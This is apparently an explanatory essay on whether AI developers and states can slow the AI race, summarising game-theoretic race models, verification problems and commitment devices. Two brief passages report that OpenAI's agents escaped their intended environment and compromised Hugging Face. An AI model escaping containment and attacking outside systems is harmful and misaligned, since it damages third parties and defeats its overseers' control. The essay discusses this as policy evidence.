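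Even if no laboratory can stop alone, several might be able to stop together. According to a report summarized by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially and would not achieve its wider safety aims. The report instead recommends that leading laboratories in several countries pause at the same time, subject to verification.

Not every safety measure helps rivals catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt America. That is a fair answer to someone who opposes any regulation for fear of China, but it can't settle how much of its lead America would lose by pausing for years.

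### Racers who see no danger

The heads of several leading companies say they do see a danger. The same treaty proposal quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization, along with similar warnings from Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the remark as part of a debate within OpenAI about how fast it could safely go.

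Some people warn of catastrophe while building AI, and Andreessen advises readers to watch what they do and ignore what they say. He suspects some of wanting credit for the importance of their work, and others of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. The advice is sensible, but building AI doesn't prove that an executive's warnings are insincere, because he may also build it because he doesn't trust his competitors. A better test is whether he accepts checks that would bind him as well as them.

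A racer who really sees no danger is harder to deal with, because he gains nothing from an agreement to avoid it. Carlsmith notes that a government might still join for other reasons, such as preventing bioterrorism or stopping one nation from seeking military supremacy. If a racer stays out and is far behind, the others have some years before he catches up. If he is at the front, even a short slowdown requires someone to compel him or change his mind.

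An accident can also persuade a company in the race to restrain itself when warnings have not. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its own agents, AI systems that act with some independence, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI already claimed to see the danger, though, so it is not the hardest kind of company to persuade.

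### Leaders who lose their jobs

A board can dismiss a chief executive who gives up a lead, and voters can remove a president. Their replacements could undo a slowdown even if everyone who agreed to it was sincere. Carlsmith lists changes of political leadership among the reasons a long pause would be hard to sustain.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of staying in an agreement at each presidential election. The chance that it is still a member after three elections is about 51%, and after ten about 11%. On these invented odds, the turnover of leaders makes a permanent halt very unlikely, but a slowdown of a few years is still quite possible.

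The claim also assumes that whoever takes over will want to go faster. That may be true when investors choose the new leader, since they can see a loss of market share more easily than a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Voters have less reason to prefer speed. After a serious accident, they might well vote out a leader who wanted to race and elect one who didn't.

### Stopping forever and slowing down

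The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 accepts part of the inevitability view. According to Axios' *First look*, its six authors think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. They want the world's major powers to make a deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would then spend perhaps a decade on development that might otherwise take a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wants the companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that outsiders can check their work.

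A delay of fourteen years is longer than any in the table above. But the plan doesn't stop frontier development, so a hidden project would have to catch up with companies that were still advancing. Disclosure would make it harder for the companies to do secret work, but Carlsmith warns that algorithms shared among rivals would probably leak to illicit projects and shorten the time available. Kokotajlo doesn't predict that governments will adopt the plan, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

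Hidden research, new entrants and changes of leadership all limit how long a slowdown can last, but none of them shows that the leading developers couldn't hold back together for two or three years. Even a slowdown that short could fail if a front-runner sees no danger. It could also fail for lack of an enforcer, if the states really are in a prisoner's dilemma and no threat of retaliation changes their payoffs.

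Cowen's remark that America's enemies won't slow down is a claim about what those governments want. If true, it would rule out a joint slowdown of any length. His broader claim that little could slow AI is harder to reconcile with his own allowance for political circumstances, since an agreement between governments would be one.

### What would count as evidence

A race that continues is poor evidence for any one of the five claims, because mutual distrust would produce the same result. More specific events would be better evidence for distinguishing the claims.

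| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce restraint | Governments pass limits on AI and let companies ignore them; a state breaks an agreement and the others do nothing | A company holds back a system because the law requires it; rival states keep to a limit for years |
| Nobody can see cheating | A large secret project comes to light only after it has succeeded | Other states find secret projects early; algorithms improve much more slowly where chips are scarce |
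| Another racer replaces the one that stops | A leader pauses, and a follower catches up and passes it without slowing | Followers slow down when the leader does, or take years to catch up |
| Some racers see no danger | A developer at the front has a serious accident and changes nothing | The same developer accepts a costly limit after seeing evidence of danger |
| Leaders who stop lose their jobs | Boards or voters remove people because they slowed down | Leaders slow down and keep their posts, or their successors keep the policy |

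## Race models in which safety is chosen once

A developer can also choose a middle course between racing and holding back, taking slightly fewer precautions to go slightly faster. In the simplest formal models of an AI race, each developer makes this choice once and can't revise it. In most of these models, restraint means going slower for the sake of safety, but in one it means giving away part of the prize.

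### Capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety of 0.4 succeeds 40% of the time and causes a disaster the other 60%. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team's own success is worth 1 to it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much worse a rival's success is for it than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In Carlsmith's example,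 *x* was the value of a world led by the rival, so *e* is 1 − *x*.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader has chosen a safety of *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to be less safe than the leader by more than the lead. The follower can therefore win with a safety just under *s* − lead, and winning is then worth that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

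*s* − lead ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ lead/*e*.

The leader gains nothing by being less safe than this, because it is already winning. It therefore chooses a safety of lead/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*, which matches the formula in the paper. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model, and adds that the follower's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's.

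With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The follower could win with a safety of almost 0.2, but its payoff would be no higher than the 0.2 it gets by losing. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with almost 0.4, a higher payoff than the 0.3 it would get by losing. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety.

In this model, a larger lead makes the leader more cautious, but less so when enmity is higher. Each extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.2 to the leader's safety at an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.1 at an enmity of 1.

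### What promises and time would change

The leader would prefer both teams to be fully safe, because it would then win and get 1, the best possible result. With a lead of 0.2 it gets only 0.4, because if it were fully safe, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.8 and would get only 0.5 by losing. A binding promise of full safety from the follower would help both teams, raising the leader's result from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

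Armstrong and colleagues do not model promises, but their payoffs show what a leader could achieve by binding itself. Suppose the lead is only 0.1, with enmity still at 0.5. The leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. Suppose instead that it commits itself to full safety before the follower chooses. The follower then wins, but it only has to lower its own safety to just under 0.9 to do so. The risk of disaster falls to just over 10%, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.45.

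The leader gains by letting the follower win, but only if its commitment is binding. It could otherwise wait for the follower to choose a safety of almost 0.9, then retake first place by being very slightly less safe than it had promised. The leader must also benefit enough from the follower's victory. At an enmity of 1 it would get nothing from losing, and even at 0.5 the advantage of committing disappears once the lead reaches 0.2.

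The model also leaves out time, so the follower can't catch up and neither side can respond to what the other does. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a hostile and capable follower cuts corners on safety while it is still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival may therefore be more dangerous than no lead.

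There is a little evidence on how people behave in a race with repeated choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

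In an exploratory analysis, players who were ahead chose the unsafe step less often, at least when both sides had just been safe. This is weak evidence that leaders are cautious, because the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. There was much clearer evidence that players were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe, a response that is impossible when everyone chooses once.

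### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, the leader is often too far ahead for a follower to catch up by cutting safety. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

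| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows every other team's capability as well as its own, even a strong leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Extra teams make close finishes more likely, so this problem is worse among companies than among states, because more companies are near the front.

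The comparison between private and public knowledge of teams' capabilities depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which luck affects who wins. In one of their examples, private and public knowledge are equally dangerous when a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. If that lead wins less often, public knowledge is safer.

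Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. But this one shows that a false claim to be ahead can speed up a rival.

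If an honest leader opens its work to inspection so that rivals can check its promises, it also shows them how large its lead is. A rival that learns it is close behind may be more tempted to cut corners than one that is unsure.

### Pledging part of the prize

The leader's safety is lead/*e*, so a leader that can't increase its lead could try to reduce enmity. One way to do this is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

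The winner gives away a fraction *t* of the prize. Companies may value the donation less than money they keep, and a second kind of enmity, *d*, measures how much less. If *d* is 0.2, a prize that goes entirely to good causes is worth 0.8 to every company, whether it won or lost. The loser therefore gets something from the winner's success, and the gap between winning and losing narrows. The companies choose their safety as if their enmity had fallen to

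*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

The table follows the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and sets *d* at 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected value | Follower's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| about 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| all | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

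The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging about 65% of the prize, because the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. This is the leader's best pledge, since a larger one would give up more of the prize without adding any safety. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that companies don't wait for others to sign.

They conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning their positions in the race, which would make the pledge credible. But in their model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity is fully safe without the pledge. In their standard example, with two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the lead is that large about 56% of the time. In those cases the pledge would leave the leader worse off without making it any safer, so the leader would want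 to withdraw more often than not.

Even a leader that wants the clause during the race has a reason to break it afterwards. In the example, keeping the whole prize would give the winner 1 instead of 0.87. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This is the power shift problem again, which the model avoids by assuming that the winner pays. A government might still be able to make a company pay, but nobody could make a state keep the promise Aschenbrenner suggests.

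A leader could also compensate the follower during the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but whether it can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Paying to join a safety pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to pledge safety. Two developers race over many rounds, developing either safely or unsafely in each. Safe development is slower and costs more. A developer that wins unsafely may have a disaster and lose everything it gained. Before the race, both can pay to join a pledge to develop safely, which takes effect only if both join. A developer that breaks the pledge can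 be punished with a loss of speed.

The players copy others who are doing well instead of calculating what to do, so successful strategies spread through the population. Each of the five strategies has a plain name here beside its original label.

| Strategy | Joins the pledge? | How it develops | Punishes pledge-breakers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer (PS) | yes | safely with another member, otherwise unsafely | yes, at some cost to its own speed |
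| Free-rider (AS-in) | yes | safely with another member, otherwise unsafely | no |
| Cheat (AU-in) | yes | unsafely | no |
| Safe outsider (AS-out) | no | safely | no |
| Unsafe outsider (AU-out) | no | unsafely | no |

Which strategy spreads depends on the risk of disaster. In the main example, unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development. If the risk is below about 33%, being unsafe is better for each player and for the group, and unsafe outsiders take over. If it is above about 78%, players are safe even without a pledge. Between those figures, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but without a pledge or punishment, individual players tend to become unsafe.

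Pledges spread in the lower part of this middle range. Enforcers do well there because they choose safety only with other signatories, so an outsider can't exploit them by refusing to sign. Punishment also has to hurt the cheat much more than the enforcer. It works well when it cuts the cheat's speed by 1 and the enforcer's by 0.3, but some cheats survive if both lose 1.

The free-riders keep their promises but leave the punishing to others. While there are no cheats to punish, they do exactly as well as enforcers, so nothing stops them from gradually replacing the enforcers. Cheats could then join the pledge and break it at little risk. An outside institution can prevent this by doing the punishing itself. Han and colleagues found that this works about as well as punishment by peers, though less well in the middle range when they halved the penalty.

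They suggest the European Union or the United Nations as possible institutions. The European Union could fine a company, but it is hard to see how the United Nations could slow down a powerful state's research. Peer punishment has a similar weakness, because a follower that is far behind may be unable to hurt the leader. The model doesn't deal with this, since nobody in it starts with a lead.

The model also counts a disaster as a loss only to the developer that took the risk. Below a 33% risk, punishing every unsafe developer makes the group worse off, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, as people fear from advanced AI, society should accept unsafe development in a much smaller range of cases.

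### Four regimes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of model to a moratorium on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, and if a pausing state wins there is none. The outcome depends on four parameters:

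- the capability gap, which is the lead;
- the winner's advantage, which plays the same part as enmity;
- the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which gives the weaker state a better chance of winning.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be worse, and they find four regimes. In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints.

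The table uses their formulas and assumes that the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1). Each cell gives the level of harm from losing control at which the regime occurs.

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
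| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.93 | above 3.93 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the follower races, it wins only 62% of the time, but the chance of losing control falls from 15% to about 6% because only a follower's victory is now dangerous. Pausing is worthwhile for the leader once the harm from losing control exceeds 1.35. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it will keep racing unless the harm from losing control is at least 3.56.

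A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The minimum cost at which a follower will join a pause rises from 1.59 when the two are level to 3.93 when the lead is 0.3. This counts against the idea that followers who expect to lose have the most reason to accept terms, at least when the only option is for both sides to pause. If the leader could credibly promise to share enough to cut the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, a follower 0.2 behind would pause at a cost of 2.19 instead of 3.56.

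The model's pause is much milder than a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and at a lead of 0.2 that state is usually the leader. A moratorium would deny both states the prize, so the leader would have more to lose by agreeing to one than by agreeing to the pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and government steps such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This evidence shows worry, but not how a government would weigh losing control against winning the race. The model also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, so it does not cover a race in which only one of them sees little danger.

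In Subversion, the leader can't respond when the follower starts to gain on it, because it has already made its only choice. Fudenberg and Koh remove this restriction by letting firms pause and resume whenever they like.

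## A race model in which the leader can pause and resume

In a September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm holds back only while that is its best option, with no agreement or deposit to bind it, so if the leader slows down in this model, its restraint is credible without outside help.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so racing for half a time unit adds 0.5. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant rate *g* whatever the firms do.

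There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further past it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing systems stay unsafe until the threshold rises to their level.

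If *g* is 0.5, firms that have reached the threshold can continue at half speed forever without risk. This is pacing, as opposed to racing or pausing.

### The price of slowing down

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2 and β is 1. An extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's profit by about 22%, and an extra 0.1 for its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, each earns about 11% more, even though they compete.

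The danger is harder to express as one number because it may grow during the race. Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the real, changing risk. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one time unit.

A firm that paces at 0.5 instead of racing gives up 0.5 of capability in every time unit. If it slows down alone, that costs it α × 0.5 = 1 in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each also gains β × 0.5 = 0.5 from having a less capable rival, so the net cost is 0.5. Slowing down is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is larger than this cost. The effective hazard must therefore be above 0.5 for the firms to benefit from slowing down together, and above 1 for one of them to benefit from slowing down alone. For any pace *g*, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β)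 and (1 − *g*)α.

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem turns this into a statement about equilibrium. They look for plans that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold now stand, and that neither firm could improve on from any such position. This is a version of Selten's test, so it rules out empty threats. They compare a racing plan, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing plan, in which a firm that is behind races until it draws level and the two then pace along the threshold together. In the example:

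- if the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps two level firms pacing along the threshold forever;
- if it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- if it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The paper illustrates the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. It can race at once, or it can pace until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 time units. If the rival never stops racing, the leader must then resume racing without its lead. Pacing first is then worth 0.3396 times the leader's current profit per time unit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448 times that profit. The table adds the case in which the rival does pace after catching up, and repeats the comparison at a lower and a higher hazard,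 all calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, rival never stops | Leader slows, rival then paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

The leader races at a hazard of 0.3 and slows down at 1.2, whatever it expects its rival to do. At 0.9, its choice depends on how it expects the rival to respond. By slowing down, it gains about 7% if the rival slows down too and loses 1.5% if the rival doesn't, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow is above about 17%. At a hazard of 0.8, that threshold is about 46%.

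These requirements are fairly low, but the leader has to give up its lead before it learns what the follower will do. The follower races until it draws level under both plans, so its behavior while catching up doesn't show what it will do afterwards.

A lead also matters because it lets the leader stop advancing the frontier until the follower catches up. Universal racing breaks down above the upper cutoff only because the leader can do this and prefers the short period of safety to continued racing.

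### Giving up the lead

If the risk is small just past the threshold and grows with distance, the leader may do best to race to a chosen point beyond the threshold and then pause until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold arrives first, the leader paces along it until the follower draws level. If the follower arrives first, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them. Then they pace together. If the risk instead jumps to its full level at the threshold, the leader has no reason to go only a little way past it, so it either slows down immediately or races forever.

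Either way, the leader loses its whole lead if it slows down. In this model, the follower keeps racing because it can do so without adding to the danger and earns more as it advances. It also has a tactical reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait when the follower is further behind.

So in the middle range, a large lead can prevent restraint. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold slows down for a follower up to about 0.29 behind. At a hazard of 0.8 the limit is about 0.17, and at 0.6 it is only about 0.04. A leader further ahead than the limit races forever, even if it is certain that its rival would pace after catching up. A larger lead made the leader more cautious in the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, but Fudenberg and Koh's leader has to share the market as an equal, which it is less willing to do the more it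 would lose. Above the upper cutoff, the danger makes a leader on the threshold slow down however large its lead.

A late pause may not be worthwhile either. If the firms are level but already beyond the threshold, pausing leaves them in danger until the threshold reaches them. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they will pause only if that can happen within about 0.12 time units. Otherwise they keep racing, because they would forgo growth by waiting and still be exposed to disaster.

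In older economic models of patent races, the follower gives up much more easily. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out. This happens when research is too expensive for both firms to profit from competing to the end and the follower has no way to get ahead of the leader. Even a good chance of winning by luck won't keep the follower in the race unless it also has some chance of becoming the favorite, for instance through an early breakthrough or because the leader sees its progress only after a delay.

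In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added uncertainty about the technology and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

If followers in AI gave up this easily, a leader could slow down at little risk, unless its slowdown gave them new hope of catching up. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model never gives up, because development costs it nothing and it earns money even in second place. Real AI companies can also make money in second place, but they spend heavily on computing power, so one that ran out of funds might drop out as the patent models predict.

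### Progress that rivals can't see

In the race described so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. But AI companies build and test systems before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. During the delay, the rival can't see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger.

In the middle range, a simple threat sustains pacing. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has raced, and then it races forever. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium in that range. But a firm that cheats can now race in secret for the whole delay and build a lead that its rival can never close. With *g* at 0.5, a delay of 0.4 time units allows a secret lead of 0.2.

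The paper's fourth proposition gives three results. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't survive any delay. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a delay of any length. Between the cutoffs, it survives delays up to a maximum length, provided the hazard never rises to the upper cutoff.

Fudenberg and Koh give an equation for this maximum but no numerical examples. Solving it with α at 2, β at 1, *g* at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard gives these limits:

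| Constant hazard | Value of cheating if the rival sees it at once | Value of cheating if the rival never sees it | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

Pacing is worth 0.4 in every row. As the delay grows, the value of cheating rises from the second column towards the third, and pacing fails once cheating is worth more than 0.4. For pacing to hold in a less dangerous race, rivals need to see each other's actions sooner.

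These delays can't be read as months. If a time unit is ten years, a delay of 0.35 is three and a half years, but profits grow by only about 10% a year when both firms race. If a time unit is one year, the same delay is about four months and profits nearly triple every year, but the firms value a dollar of next year's profit at only 5 cents. In the model, if growth, risk and discounting all speed up tenfold, the longest tolerable delay becomes a tenth as long.

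Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing themselves to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier AI models, could shorten or remove the delay. Openness helps here because the rival can respond to what it sees, whereas in the one-shot models, showing a rival that it was close behind could make the race more dangerous. But openness isn't sufficient, because with any delay, two firms that are level and both expect a race will still race, even at a hazard where pacing would also be an equilibrium.

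The assumption that only deployed models are dangerous is doubtful. A company's most advanced system could attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, before anyone had bought access to it. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that cheats exposes itself to disaster sooner, so cheating is less tempting than in the table. But the firm also exposes its rival to that danger without the rival knowing.

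### When a firm can't restart

The ability to resume also protects the leader. In an earlier companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that stopping is permanent, because rebuilding a firm's teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. The danger comes only from further development, so it disappears when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees the other stop immediately, both stop within a predictable limit. With a delay, each would rather stop second. *Racing to Ruin* explains that until the rival notices, the firm that stopped first loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain. If it is short enough, and profits meet a technical condition, they always stop eventually, but they overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

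Faster detection can still do harm if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. It makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival follows sooner, but it also reduces the loss from waiting, because a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will get it sooner. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and restore it only when detection becomes faster still.

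A leader that can restart can abandon a slowdown if its rivals don't respond, as in the example at 0.9, where its loss was only 1.5%. Real companies are probably somewhere between a leader that can restart and one that can't. They can restart a paused training run, but may not be able to win back researchers or customers who left during a long pause.

### More firms, other losses and unequal fears

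With several rivals, the leader needs more than one of them to respond with restraint. *Racing to Ruin* shows that firms stop within a limit, and this result extends to any number of firms because each one that stops knows the others will see it. But the result requires firms to observe each other perfectly and be completely confident that every rival is rational, which are strong assumptions for five or six companies.

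*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, total speed rises, safety falls, and catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them builds AGI. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

A commitment may nevertheless work better in a model like this. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes research in which competitors should respond by slowing down if one company convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach. Fudenberg and Koh's follower doesn't slow down until it has caught up, whereas a rival that slows down immediately leaves the leader with some of its lead.

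Profit is also a poor measure of the harm a disaster would do. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the harm to society into account. At a constant hazard of 0.5, the two firms are indifferent between racing and pacing, although racing carries a 39% chance of disaster in a single time unit. Cooperation between the firms doesn't guarantee restraint either. If they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns racing and both earn more than they would by pacing safely.

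Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Two hostile states would gain more at each other's expense than two firms do, which the model can represent with a higher β. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the upper cutoff stays at 1 but the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because states whose gains mostly cancel out give up little by slowing down together. Stronger rivalry therefore widens the range in which both sides would do better by pacing but neither wants to slow down alone.

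That is encouraging only if the real race is as open-ended as the model assumes. In the model, both sides have the same top speed, so a follower can always catch a leader that slows down, and no lead is decisive. If AI sped up its own development, the leader's top speed would rise with its lead. A state might then expect to win with a short secret sprint, and its rival's threat to race in response would no longer deter it.

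The speed of safety research doesn't depend on the firms in this model either, though many people want a slowdown so that developers can do more of it. Faster safety progress favors pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.8, previously in the middle range, becomes high enough to rule out universal racing. But safety researchers may need more capable systems to study, so a slowdown could also lower *g*. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and firms could no longer sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.6. These figures are a rough guide, because the theorem treats *g* as fixed.

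The model's least realistic assumption today is that both firms know the hazard and can see the threshold. Suppose the leader believes the hazard is 1.2 and the follower believes it is 0.3. The leader slows down without needing a promise from the follower. The follower catches up, sees no reason to stop and goes past the threshold. If the lead was 0.1, the leader's restraint has delayed the danger by 0.2 time units.

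*Racing to Ruin* includes a related doubt, about whether a rival would ever stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. Some coordination is guaranteed only when trust is high, and the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever is then roughly proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is unstoppable. A leader that could halve its rival's doubts would therefore cut that chance to about a quarter of its previous level.

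## Costly signals and guarantees that could make a leader's promise believable

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can always catch up with a leader that slows down. If a lead can become permanent, a follower also has to worry about what the leader will do with it. The leader then has to offer a different kind of restraint by promising, while it is still getting stronger, not to use its advantage against its rivals.

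### Why growing power undermines a promise

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why they may fight anyway. Nobody can force them to keep the settlement, and a state that is growing stronger will want better terms later. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while it has a better chance of winning.

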